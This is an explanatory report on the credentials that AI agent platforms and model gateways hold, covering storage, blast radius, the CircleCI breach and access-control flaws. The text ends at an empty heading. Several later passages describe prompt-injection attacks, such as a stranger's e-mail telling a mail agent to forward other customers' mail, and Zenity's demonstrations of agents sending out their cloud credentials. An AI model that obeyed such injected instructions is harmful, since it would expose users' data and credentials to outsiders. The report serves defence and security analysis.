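# Agent orchestration platforms and the credentials they concentrate

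## What agent platforms are and which credentials they hold

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its next step and then carries out that step through other software, for instance by searching a mailbox or updating a customer record. The model only produces text, so another program has to send it the request, interpret the reply, contact the mailbox or database, and track the task's progress. An agent platform is software for building, connecting or running agents, along with simpler automated workflows whose author fixed every step in advance.

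Almost every service an agent contacts requires proof that the caller is allowed to use it. A credential is a secret that provides this proof, such as a password or an API key (a long random string that identifies an account to a service). Because the platform makes all the calls, it holds the credentials for all of these services, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

### Types of platform

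In a low-code builder, people assemble a workflow by joining visual blocks. Langflow is a free, open-source example. Flowise is another builder, and its *Introduction* lists three editors, the simplest of which lets a beginner set up a chat assistant that answers from uploaded files. n8n is a more general automation tool that also supports agents. Its blocks ("nodes") start workflows on a schedule, transform data, run code or connect to outside services, and it has hundreds of ready-made connections, according to an August 2026 article in The Hacker News by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials.

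Workflow engines do similar work but rely less on visual diagrams. In Kestra, the author writes a text file that lists tasks, and the engine runs them in order. The sample in Kestra's *Store and Access Sensitive Information Securely* fetches names and cities from a company database and uploads them to Amazon cloud storage, without using a language model. This report includes such engines because companies run their AI pipelines on them. In an account of three intrusions published on 26 August 2026, Microsoft treated a Kestra installation and a model gateway as AI workloads. Workflow engines and low-code builders overlap, and n8n could be classed as either.

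A model gateway is a server that passes requests from many applications to many model providers and holds the providers' keys. LiteLLM, the gateway that comes up most often below, picks a provider for each request, attaches that provider's key and forwards the request. The cloud security company Wiz points out in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that one LiteLLM server can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini at once. The applications never receive those keys. Each user or team instead gets a virtual key that works only at the gateway, and LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes how an administrator can limit each key's models, spending and period of validity. LiteLLM also connects agents to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and stores credentials for those tools.

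Companies can install Langflow, Flowise, n8n, Kestra and LiteLLM on their own servers. Hosted services run customers' agents on the vendor's servers. n8n also sells a hosted version, and Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* describes a service in which employees build agents, share them with colleagues and schedule them to run repeatedly. Gumloop, a smaller vendor, offers built-in connections to Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. Its *How Do I Use Environment Variables and Secrets in Workflows?* says customers who use these connections have no API keys to manage. But Gumloop's servers still need authority to open a customer's Gmail account, so Gumloop holds some form of credential for it.

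It is hard to tell how many organisations use agent platforms. The figures here come from GitGuardian and Wiz, which both sell protection for the things they count. GitGuardian reported in August 2026 that n8n's public code repository had nearly 200,000 stars on GitHub and that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, showed more than 100,000 n8n installations. Stars are bookmarks, so they are a poor measure of use. The Shodan figure counts real servers, but it includes abandoned and experimental ones and excludes any that a company keeps off the public internet. Wiz reported in 2026 that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software and 81% use managed AI services. "AI software" also includes tools such as notebooks and model servers, so the 90% is at best an upper limit for the self-hosted platforms described here.

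### A support-mail agent and its credentials

Suppose a shop uses a low-code builder to create a workflow for answering support mail, with a gateway between the builder and the model. Every few minutes the platform opens the support mailbox and fetches new messages. In one, a customer complains that a parcel has not arrived. A few lines of code written by an employee remove the e-mail signature and extract the order number. The platform looks up the order in the customer database and sends the message and the order record through the gateway to a model, with an instruction to draft a reply. The platform then saves the draft in the database next to the customer's record, where a member of staff reads it, corrects it and sends it.

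This modest task, in which nothing goes wrong, involves the following credentials.

| Credential | Who issues it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Access token for the mailbox | The mail provider, after an employee approves the connection | Reading the mailbox, and also sending or deleting mail if the approval covered that |
| Database username and password | The shop's database administrator | Reading and writing whichever tables the administrator opened to that account |
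| Virtual key | The gateway, on an administrator's instruction | Requests to certain models, within a budget and a time limit if the administrator set them |
| Model provider's API key, which the gateway keeps | The model provider | Requests to the provider's models, at the shop's expense |
| Platform API key, for starting the workflow from another program | The low-code builder | Usually, whatever the user who created it may do on the platform |
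| Administrator key of the gateway (LiteLLM's "master key") | Whoever installs the gateway | Full control of the gateway, including the creation of new virtual keys |
| Encryption key of the low-code builder | The builder itself at first start, or whoever installs it | Decrypting the credentials that the builder stores |

The mailbox token is an example of delegated access. The employee signs in at the mail provider and approves a list of permissions. The provider then gives the platform an access token limited to those permissions, so the platform never receives the employee's password. Access tokens tend to expire quickly, so for a workflow that runs day and night, the provider usually also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that the platform can use to get new access tokens without asking anyone.

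Only the issuer of a credential can cancel it. A Langflow administrator can delete a Langflow key, and it stops working at once. But Langflow's *API keys and authentication* warns that deleting the stored copy of a model provider's key leaves the key itself valid until it is revoked with the provider. The same is true of the shop's mailbox token and database password, so after a break-in somebody has to cancel each credential with its issuer. Langflow's own keys carry the full privileges of the person who made them, and on a single-user installation that person is always a "superuser", an administrator without restrictions.

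### Where the credentials are kept

The simplest place to store a credential is an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Kestra's free edition reads its secrets from environment variables at startup and decodes them from base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. Kestra acknowledges that this method adds no encryption on disk and keeps no record of who read which secret, and that every workflow on the installation can read every secret. If the shop ran its mail agent there, a colleague's unrelated label-printing workflow could fetch the password to the customer database.

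Low-code builders more often encrypt credentials and keep them in a database. When an employee types a mailbox or database credential into a form, the platform encrypts it and stores only the encrypted version. According to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, n8n generates a random encryption key on first launch and saves it in a local folder, unless the operator supplies one through an environment variable, and an operator who loses the key has to enter every credential again. Flowise's *Environment Variables* describes a similar arrangement, with the option of keeping the key in Amazon's secret store, and adds that Flowise retrieves the key each time it decrypts the credentials in a workflow. Langflow also encrypts its stored credentials, according to Langflow's *Global variables*. EnterpriseDB, a database company that packages Langflow for its customers, notes that one key covers all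 users' credentials, so a compromise of the database or the key exposes everyone's.

n8n has since added a second layer. In the scheme that n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* sets out, the key from the first launch encrypts a further key, and that further key encrypts the credentials. The operator can replace the inner key at any time. n8n then uses the new one for whatever it writes from that point on, while older records stay under the old key until somebody next edits them. Replacement does nothing about the past, however. An intruder who copied the database last month, and who also has the outer key, can still read last month's credentials. For a stolen outer key n8n's advice is to move to a fresh installation and also to replace every stored credential at its issuer.

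The third place is an external secret store, a dedicated service such as HashiCorp Vault or AWS Secrets Manager that keeps secrets and releases them to authorised programs. According to n8n's *Use external secret stores*, the feature is available only on Enterprise plans. Kestra also reserves it for paid editions, while LiteLLM can read provider keys from several such stores. With an external store, the platform no longer has to keep the secrets in its own database, but it must still be able to fetch them. Kestra's *Integrate External Secret Managers* lists what Kestra needs for each store, which for AWS includes permission to read secret values. n8n can sign in to AWS with a stored access key or with an identity that the cloud assigns to the machine. One of Kestra's options for CyberArk, another store, needs no password, because CyberArk recognises the Kestra server by its network address,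 which any program running on that server shares, and an application identifier.

None of these designs makes the credentials permanently unreadable, although websites have done this with passwords for decades. They store a hash, which a site can calculate from the password but can't turn back into the password. When a user signs in, the site repeats the calculation on the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash.

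LiteLLM uses both methods. Its *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the gateway stores virtual keys as hashes and encrypts the credentials in its database. It can hash a virtual key because it only has to check the key when somebody else presents it. But LiteLLM has to present the provider's key to OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither would accept a hash, so the gateway must be able to recover the original. The mail agent's platform must do the same with the mailbox token and the database password.

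Whichever of the three places a company chooses, the platform must be able to get a usable credential when the workflow runs. It can read an environment variable from startup, decrypt a credential stored in an encrypted database, or request one from an external store. n8n probably also keeps external secrets in memory between runs, since its *External secrets* gives five minutes as the default interval for checking the store for changes. A short-lived token limits how long a thief could use it, but the platform must still have it to make the call. Encryption helps protect credentials from a thief who gets a backup or a copy of the database without the key, but it helps much less against someone who controls the running platform. It also doesn't necessarily cover the rest of the data. LiteLLM leaves request logs and cached prompts in plain text, and in the shop's case those would contain customers'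 letters.

### Why the platforms run code

Ready-made blocks don't cover every task. The shop's order numbers have their own format, and no vendor has a block for extracting them, so an employee writes six lines of Python. All the low-code builders allow for this. n8n has nodes that run code, and Flowise has nodes that run JavaScript, which by default can use only a limited set of software libraries. Langflow is the most permissive. Langflow's *Security* calls the product a "code execution platform" and says that users can run any Python they like with full access to the server process, its files and its network. It also says that users who share a process are not isolated from one another. Kestra is also built to execute tasks, so anyone who can create a workflow there can generally get the server to run a program.

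Authentication is the first control on access to these platforms. It checks that a person or program is who it claims to be, usually with a password or key. Langflow's automatic login setting removes this check from its visual editor and signs every visitor in as the superuser. Wiz lists Langflow among AI tools that ship without authentication, but Langflow's current official packages and container images turn automatic login off, so the description fits older installations better than new ones. LiteLLM would accept every request if it had no administrator key, but current versions refuse to start without one.

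Authentication alone does not stop an ordinary user on a Langflow server with many accounts from writing a component and having the server execute it. Langflow's *Block custom components* describes this as expected behaviour, "not a defect". Operators can restrict the right to administrators. According to the newer edition of *Block custom components*, a coming release will make that restriction the default, and upgrades will also apply it to existing installations.

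The other common safeguard is a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which code can run without reaching the rest of the machine. It protects only against the code that runs inside it. Langflow's optional sandbox contains the code that users enter in its Python interpreter blocks. Custom components are a larger risk, and the sandbox does not contain them because Langflow runs them in the main server process before it applies the sandbox.

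### How flaws get names and scores

A remote code execution flaw lets someone run their own program on another's server over the network. Any visitor who can do this on an ordinary website has found a flaw. On an agent platform, running code may be routine, and whether it counts as a flaw depends on whether the person had permission and whether the code stayed inside the limits the vendor promised. Vendors and researchers therefore sometimes disagree about whether a report describes a vulnerability.

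When they do agree, the flaw normally receives a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a number. It also gets a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10, which takes into account how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, what access the attacker needs beforehand and how much damage can follow. CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in n8n, scored 9.9. A high score does not mean that anyone has used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the KEV catalogue, a list of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited, and added the n8n flaw to it on 11 March 2026.

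Much of the other evidence about attackers comes from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to record attacks. Wiz runs decoys of a range of AI services, including LiteLLM, Flowise and Langflow, and has reported on 90 days of activity on them. Customers have no reason to use a decoy, so nearly all the recorded activity is scanning or attack. The records give a good view of what intruders try and which credentials they look for first. They cannot show how often the same attempts work against a company's real server, which may run newer software and have its login enabled.

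## Why gathering credentials in one place changes the risk

The shop's low-code builder holds a mailbox token, a database password and a virtual key for one small workflow, and each new workflow on the same installation adds more. Wiz calls this build-up credential concentration. Credentials are concentrated when one component holds many of them, or can fetch them in usable form, so a single break-in exposes them all.

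Secrets sprawl is nearly the reverse of concentration. Copies of the same credential are scattered across code, configuration files, images and messages, and a thief needs only one of them. A company can easily have both problems. If it moves its OpenAI key into a gateway but leaves the old copies in ten configuration files, thieves can now find the key in eleven places.

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. When the shop's gateway crashes, the agent can't draft replies, but nobody has stolen anything. The usual fix is a second gateway with the same keys, which makes an outage less likely but gives an intruder another way to reach them. People often confuse the risk of an outage with the risk of theft. Stay Safe Online, an American public-advice site, lists losing access to a password manager and having an attacker break into it as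 separate drawbacks, but uses "single point of failure" for the break-in.

A credential is over-privileged if it allows far more than its task requires, no matter how many others are stored with it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which examines five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, treats this as a different failure from leaving credentials readable by any program on the machine. A platform can hold a hundred keys without being over-privileged if each key can only read one table, and a key with full control of the company's cloud account is over-privileged even if it is stored alone.

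### Blast radius

The blast radius of a component is the set of systems an intruder can reach after taking it over. It includes the component itself, every system that accepts a credential held there, every system that accepts a credential found on those systems, and so on until there are no new systems to add.

The idea is older than agent platforms. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) drew a company's machines, accounts and user groups as points, with an arrow from one point to another wherever the first could control the second. If a chain of arrows leads from one machine to another, an intruder on the first can take over the second. They mapped an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, and found that an attacker starting from almost any machine could take over many others. Removing selected arrows, for instance by cancelling outdated administrator rights,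 cut the number of machines from which a large-scale attack could start by 96%. These results come from a map of permissions, and nobody tested them by attacking the organisation, but they show that a company can limit how far an attack spreads without making the first break-in harder.

For the shop's builder, the first step includes the mailbox, the customer database and the gateway. The second step might add any service that sends password-reset links to the support mailbox. The gateway is included only in a limited sense, because the builder holds just a virtual key. If the employee had pasted in the gateway's administrator key instead, the builder's blast radius would include all of the gateway's provider keys and the accounts they unlock.

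Defining blast radius as a plain set requires no estimate of probabilities, but it treats a brief look at one table the same as full control of a database, so some researchers express blast radius as a number. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, weight each service by the harm its loss would cause, then multiply the weight an intruder could reach by the probability of a compromise. Their number is not interchangeable with those in other papers, which measure different things. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) uses the expected share of a network that is compromised, and *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) measures how far apart in an organisation one user's permissions lie.

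### A hundred keys, spread out or together

Suppose a company has ten applications. Each holds ten keys that no other application has, and each has an independent 2% chance of a break-in every year. A break-in exposes all the keys in that application. Alternatively, the company could keep all 100 keys on one platform with the same 2% annual chance of a break-in.

| | Ten applications with ten keys each | One platform with 100 keys |
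|---|---|---|
| Average number of keys lost per year | 10 × 0.02 × 10 = 2 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| Chance of losing at least one key | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3% | 2% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 0.02¹⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁷ | 2% |

The average loss is the same, but moving to the platform replaces a loss of ten keys about every five years with a loss of everything about every fifty. A company that could absorb the larger loss might well prefer the platform, since it would have far fewer incidents to clean up, but a company should not choose the platform if that loss would put it out of business.

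Taipale and Lainio prove that, in general, if every issuer of credentials has the same chance *p* of compromise and the services have total weight *W*, the issuers contribute *pW* to expected harm however the services are divided among them. Splitting the services among more issuers can still help, because fewer services then get their credentials through other services that an intruder might take over. In a simulation that isolated this effect by setting the issuers' own risk to zero, dividing 32 services into several domains lowered expected harm by up to 36%. The service map came from recorded traffic, but the risk figures were synthetic, so the 36% illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about any real company.

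The table also assumes that the ten applications are breached independently. If they all run the same software, one flaw can open all of them in the same week. The average loss stays at two keys, but the chance of losing everything rises towards the platform's 2%. Spreading keys over ten copies of the same program therefore gives much less protection than the table suggests.

If the company adds one more key, its only key for a model provider, and copies it into all ten applications, a thief who breaks into any of them gets it. The key's yearly chance of loss is therefore 18.3%, compared with 2% on the platform. The company is also worse off after a theft, because the provider's records can't show which application leaked the key. Counting the new key, the average yearly loss is 2.18 keys for the applications and 2.02 for the platform.

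So far the platform has had the same 2% chance as a small application, which is generous to the platform because a server with 100 keys is worth more effort to an attacker. If its real chance is *q*, then with 100 separate keys it loses 100*q* on average, so it is the worse choice whenever *q* is above 2%. If the shared key counts as one key among 101, the break-even point rises only to about 2.2%, since 101*q* = 2.18. But if the shared key matters as much as the other 100 together, the applications' expected loss becomes 2 + 100 × 0.183 = 20.3 and the platform's becomes 200*q*, so the platform is the better choice until its chance reaches about 10%.

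Someone who cares only about the chance of any incident would accept a *q* of up to 18.3%, while someone who cares only about losing everything would never accept the platform at any realistic figure. Two careful people can therefore agree on all the numbers and still choose differently. The 2% is invented, and honeypot records can't supply a real value. Taipale and Lainio also take the probabilities as given, and acknowledge that dividing a system up may change how exposed it is.

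### The case for spreading and the case for centralising

The case against concentrating credentials starts from a premise both sides accept, that an agent platform must be able to produce each credential in usable form. Not every central service has to do this. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, contrast a store of users' decryption keys with a certification authority, which vouches for people's public keys and never learns the secret ones. Breaking into the authority lets an attacker forge certificates, but breaking into the store, which an agent platform resembles, can expose every user's secrets.

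Whoever controls the running platform seems to control every credential on it, unless something outside their control enforces rules on access. Defenders of centralising rely on such rules. *5 best practices for secrets management*, from HashiCorp, which sells a central system called Vault, recommends centralising but adds that it is not very secure without access control, which lets each program fetch only its own secrets. Many agent platforms have nothing outside the intruder's control to enforce those rules. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) describes a common design in which the stored credentials, the engine that evaluates users' formulas and the part that runs workflows share a single process or zone of trust. An intruder who escapes the formula engine's restrictions is then already inside the process or zone that holds the credentials.

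Another premise is that a collection of keys attracts attackers. Abelson and colleagues made this point about government proposals to deposit encryption keys with third parties, which they expected to create targets "more likely to be worth the cost and risk of attack". NSA and CISA's *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023) likewise calls the systems that build and release software attractive targets, and the three intrusions that Microsoft investigated in 2026 leave little doubt that agent platforms attract thieves too. Defenders of centralising can accept all of this, but they deny that more attacks must mean more successful ones, since a company can guard one store much better than ten applications.

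The strongest reply is that ten applications holding their own keys would seldom all protect them well. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc, and that many frameworks steer developers towards unencrypted environment variables. Scattered keys also leak without a break-in. A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. If each of the ten applications has a 5% chance of losing its keys each year, they lose five keys a year on average, and the platform's break-even point rises to 5%. Consumer advice follows the same reasoning. NI Cyber Security Centre's *Why You Should Use a Password Manager* (2025) recommends keeping every password in one encrypted vault because people who must remember their passwords choose weak ones and reuse them.

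A central store also makes a theft easier to contain. Its operator can replace a key once instead of hunting for copies, see in a log which program fetched it, and cap what each team spends. A stolen key that is cancelled within an hour does less harm than one that works for a year, so defenders of centralising argue that losing 100 keys from a well-run store is not necessarily worse than losing a few from places nobody watches.

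Those who favor spreading credentials across systems reply that this argument depends on an ideal store. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of the software around language models, including gateways and workflow tools, as young, quick to change and often run outside hardened production environments. The objection is strong against agent platforms but weaker against dedicated secret stores, which don't run employees' code or read incoming mail.

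Much of the disagreement eases once a company treats the gateway and the secret store as separate systems. Microsoft advises companies to treat a gateway as a "Tier-0 secrets store", one of the systems whose loss endangers everything else, but also to keep the providers' keys in a managed secret store, not in the gateway's environment variables. The gateway can still fetch the keys, but the company gains a separate log and a place to withdraw the gateway's access. The secret store also concentrates credentials, as do the brokers that some companies put between agents and their credentials. It needs credentials of its own, and Infisical, another vendor of such stores, points out that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, tells companies to keep those somewhere else. Infisical also reads OWASP as asking for common rules on replacing, cancelling and auditing secrets, which several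 stores can follow without merging. For a large organisation, this looks like the better reading of "centralise".

### The CircleCI breach of January 2023

Build servers held many credentials in one place years before agent platforms did. A build server fetches a company's source code, compiles and tests it, and often installs the result on live machines, so it needs credentials for the code host and the cloud. On 4 January 2023 CircleCI, which runs build servers for many companies, told all of them to replace every secret they had stored with it.

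CircleCI (2023) traced the breach to one engineer's laptop. On 16 December 2022, malware on the laptop stole a session that had already passed two-factor login. The engineer could create access tokens for live systems, so the intruder could too, and on 22 December the intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted this data, but the intruder took the encryption keys from a running process, a weakness that agent platforms share.

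Customers, rather than central monitoring, raised the alarm. According to Moisset's *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (2023), the security engineer Daniel Hückmann had left a decoy AWS key in his CircleCI account, and it triggered a warning to him on 27 December. Two days later, a week after the intruder's last recorded activity, a customer reported suspicious activity to CircleCI. CircleCI was able to reconstruct the intrusion afterwards from its logs, which gives the argument from logging some support, but only to a limited extent.

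Replacing credentials centrally worked better, but only for some of them. CircleCI revoked its own tokens and, with help from Atlassian, which owns the code host Bitbucket, replaced all customers' Bitbucket tokens in under four hours. Replacing the GitHub tokens took a week, even after GitHub raised its limits on automated requests. Customers had to replace the rest themselves at each issuer (Zuber, 2023, *CircleCI security alert*). A central store can therefore replace a credential quickly only if the issuer cooperates.

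The UK Ministry of Justice was one of those customers, and its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) describes the effects. Its teams had given CircleCI service accounts, which are accounts for programs, on a shared hosting platform. Some of these accounts could read every secret in their section of the platform, and the ministry found that teams had also shared accounts between sections. The breach therefore exposed secrets that nobody had stored with CircleCI. The ministry decided to replace every secret on the platform, starting with the accounts named after CircleCI, and recorded a repair time of 673 hours, about four weeks. This was difficult partly because it didn't know what some of the exposed secrets were. The concentration of credentials at CircleCI started the incident, but excessive permissions and poor records at the ministry made it much bigger.

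It is unclear how much harm the thief did with the keys. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of unauthorised access to other systems. CircleCI could not check this itself, so the true number may be higher. Even if few customers were harmed, the rest still had to assume that the thief had their keys and replace them.

### What agent platforms add

Build servers already ran customers' code close to customers' secrets, but the credentials on agent platforms give access to a wider range of things. CircleCI's customers mostly stored credentials for building and releasing software. The shop's builder can read emails from the shop's customers and change their records, and a gateway holds provider keys that a thief can immediately use to run up charges. Access to a mailbox is especially hard to contain because so many other services use email to reset passwords.

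The larger change is in who can influence the work. A build server usually takes its instructions from code the company's own developers wrote. An agent takes some of its direction from whatever text it reads, and the shop's agent reads mail from anyone who knows the address. Wiz calls this property "agent reachability" and lists it with credential concentration as a reason attackers target AI systems. In the worked example, *q* was the chance that somebody breaks into the platform and steals the keys. It leaves out the case where a stranger's e-mail gets the agent to misuse its mailbox token, because the stranger doesn't break in and the token never leaves the server.

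## Using a credential without stealing it

When a stranger's e-mail leads the shop's agent to send mail, the stranger has used the mailbox token without possessing it. A person who possesses a credential has the secret itself and can present it from any machine until the issuer cancels it. A person can also use a credential by getting a program that holds the secret to make a call for them, but then they never see the secret, can't sell it, and lose access once somebody repairs the program or switches it off.

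In the meantime, an attacker who uses the database password without stealing it can do just as much damage as one who steals it, because a copy of the customer table is worth the same either way. The misuse may also be harder to notice. Someone who has stolen the password will often connect from an unfamiliar address, but an attacker who misuses it through the shop's own builder sends requests from the same place as every legitimate request.

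### The confused deputy

A program misused in this way is called a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which features of the language people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the compiler's own directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the place for the debugging notes. The customer had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

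The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy traces the mistake to when Tymshare granted the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and when it asked to open a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using. A program is a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority for them, though they lack that authority themselves.

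Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds none satisfactory. The compiler could refuse to write debugging notes in its own directory, but some customers might have a good reason to put them there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare tried letting the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the customer already had access to that file.

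A shared agent platform is in much the same position as the compiler. It can decrypt every user's stored credentials, and it runs workflows for all of them. If a workflow refers to a credential by name or number, anyone who can edit the workflow can make it refer to someone else's. So wherever a workflow can mention a credential, the platform has to check that the user may use it.

### One user's workflow, another user's credential

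n8n disclosed several failures of this check in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-m63j-689w-3j35* (2026) describes CVE-2026-33663, in which two mistakes combined. n8n looked up some credentials by name without checking who owned them, and its permission check before each run skipped generic web credentials, which can hold a password or key for almost any web service. An ordinary member could therefore run a workflow with a colleague's credential and obtain the secret in plain text. Credentials for built-in connections such as Slack and OpenAI did not have this problem.

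| Flaw and publication date | Installations affected | What an ordinary logged-in user could do | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33663, 25 March 2026 | Community Edition only | Use another member's generic web credential and obtain the secret | 1.123.27, 2.13.3 and 2.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-54307, 16 June 2026 | Those with workflow sharing on and at least one workflow shared with a member as an Editor | Refer to credentials that belonged to others | 1.123.55, 2.25.7 and 2.26.2 |
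| CVE-2026-54305, 16 June 2026 | Enterprise installations with the Dynamic Credentials feature on | Overwrite or cancel another user's stored access tokens | 1.123.55, 2.25.7 and 2.26.2 |

CVE-2026-33663 did not affect the paid edition because that edition has additional permission checks on creating and running workflows. However, CVE-2026-54305 affected only Enterprise customers.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54307 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, n8n was vulnerable because it enforced ownership only partially. A member who could edit one shared workflow could reach credentials that nobody had shared with them. A week after publication, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-54307* (2026) listed its exploitation as "none", which is reassuring about that week but is little evidence about later months.

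CVE-2026-54305 let an intruder replace another user's tokens with tokens for the intruder's own account. According to *n8n*, the security vendor Corgea's entry on the flaw, the Dynamic Credentials feature accepted requests from any logged-in user without checking their right to the workflow or credential concerned. After such a swap, a workflow that saved the shop's order summaries to a cloud drive would keep running but upload them to the intruder's drive. The intruder would get the data without reading or using the shop's token. n8n had disclosed a narrower version of the flaw, CVE-2026-45732, in May. OSV's *GHSA-6h4j-wcr9-2vg7* (2026) reports that it let a user with read-only access to a shared credential overwrite its tokens.

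Similar flaws followed on 22 July. GitLab's *GHSA-6qc9-mqvw-jg7x* (2026) describes a check that examined a formula instead of its result. GitLab's *GHSA-cj9h-qx8g-pq2g* (2026) describes a check that missed credentials mentioned in a nested workflow. Each repair seems to have closed one route to a credential and left others open. Hardy had a similar complaint about Tymshare, where the rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors", and every new clause either introduced a security problem or broke a legitimate program.

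### What encryption protects against

n8n encrypts its stored credentials, and none of these flaws required anyone to break the encryption. In another flaw on GitLab's list, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/N8n package*, the server decrypted a credential for a user who had no right to it and used it to contact an address that the same user had chosen. Encryption helps against a stolen copy of the database, but it does nothing to stop an ordinary user when the running platform decrypts a credential on that user's behalf. Only a permission check can prevent that, however good the encryption is.

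n8n lets the owner of a credential share it with colleagues who may use it but not view it. However, a colleague who can direct the request to their own server can read the credential there, because it is sent with the request. n8n therefore lets owners list the domains to which it may send a credential. According to GitLab's *GHSA-64xh-79j6-r5v8* (2026), several of n8n's AI blocks did not enforce this list when a user supplied an address, until versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1.

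### Text that directs the agent

An attacker had to log in to n8n to exploit its flaws, but prompt injection doesn't require an account on the platform. The attacker places text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

In the shop's original workflow, the model only drafts replies for staff to check, so a malicious e-mail could do little more than spoil a draft. Suppose the shop now lets the model search the mailbox, look up orders and send replies by itself. A stranger writes to complain about a parcel and adds a request to forward other customers' e-mails. The model receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's message as one sequence of text. Developers train models to ignore instructions in messages like this, which makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. If the model follows the request, the platform forwards the e-mails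 using the shop's own token.

The mail provider will accept the agent's requests because the token allows reading and sending mail, both of which the agent has to do. The provider can't tell whether a particular message serves the shop or the stranger. Access rights limit which actions an agent can take, but an injection can succeed using only permitted actions. It would still be worthwhile to withhold the right to delete mail and restrict which recipients the agent may write to, but these measures only reduce the harm and don't remove the agent's confusion about whom it is serving.

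Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply here. A programmer could have kept Tymshare's authority apart from the customer's, because the compiler received the customer's file name separately from the name of the statistics file. A model takes in both parties' text together. For each message, the platform could give the agent only the rights to reply to the sender and read that sender's order, so an injected request to forward other people's letters would fail. This restriction works for parcel complaints, but not for an assistant whose job is to search a mailbox.

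eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* reports that Zenity, which sells protection for agents, has demonstrated such attacks on widely used products. In one, an e-mail containing injected text gave Zenity's researchers access through ChatGPT to a Google Drive account that the user had linked. Elsewhere, Zenity describes an attack in which a planted support ticket led an agent to send out stored cloud credentials, while conventional security tools recorded only valid credentials and authorised calls. Zenity has a commercial interest in claiming that older tools miss these attacks, but its explanation is plausible because those tools look for unauthorised access, and the agent's access was authorised. The demonstrations do not show how often real attackers succeed.

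### Amazon's AgentCore

Two findings published in autumn 2026 concern Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. AWS lets a customer attach a role (a set of cloud permissions) to an agent or to the sandbox where it runs code. Programs inside then receive temporary credentials for that role.

Sergio Garcia of Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, found a flaw in AWS's software kit for building such agents. The kit has a function that installs software packages in the sandbox, and it did not check the package names properly. A specially written name could make the sandbox run an attacker's command and reveal the role's credentials. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, lists three conditions for the attack: an outsider had to influence the text that reached the function, the customer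 had to have a vulnerable version of the kit, and the sandbox had to have a role attached. The text could come from a user, a file in an untrusted code repository, or other material the agent processed, so prompt injection was one possible route. The attack did not break out of the sandbox, but the credentials were already inside it.

According to Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, AWS fixed the flaw in April and had to fix it again in July, after Garcia found a way around the first fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) credits Garcia and advises customers who can't upgrade to install only packages from a fixed list. The later bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), recommends version 1.18.1 of the kit and tells customers on older versions not to pass "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. AWS thus treats a model's output like a stranger's text, which is sensible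 if such text may have shaped the output.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a finding that Zenity published on 8 October. Zenity's researchers built an agent on AgentCore and asked it in a chat message to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to their server. The agent did so without any malformed input. The role that AWS attached by default covered all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region, so one agent's credentials gave access to the others' source code, private conversations and stored API keys. The researchers also wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory. Such instructions can keep directing an agent after the temporary credentials expire, within hours, and the intruder loses access.

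AWS called this "expected and documented" behaviour and does not regard it as a vulnerability. That position has some merit, because customers could always attach a narrower role. But Cornelißen also reports that AWS made the first step harder in February and, between 22 June and 29 September, narrowed the default role so that agents could no longer use it to call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's secret store. Zenity had reported the broad role in January. Most of the potential damage came from the old default role, and customers who never changed it had no obvious reason to expect that one public agent could expose all the others.

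### Exposure without an attacker

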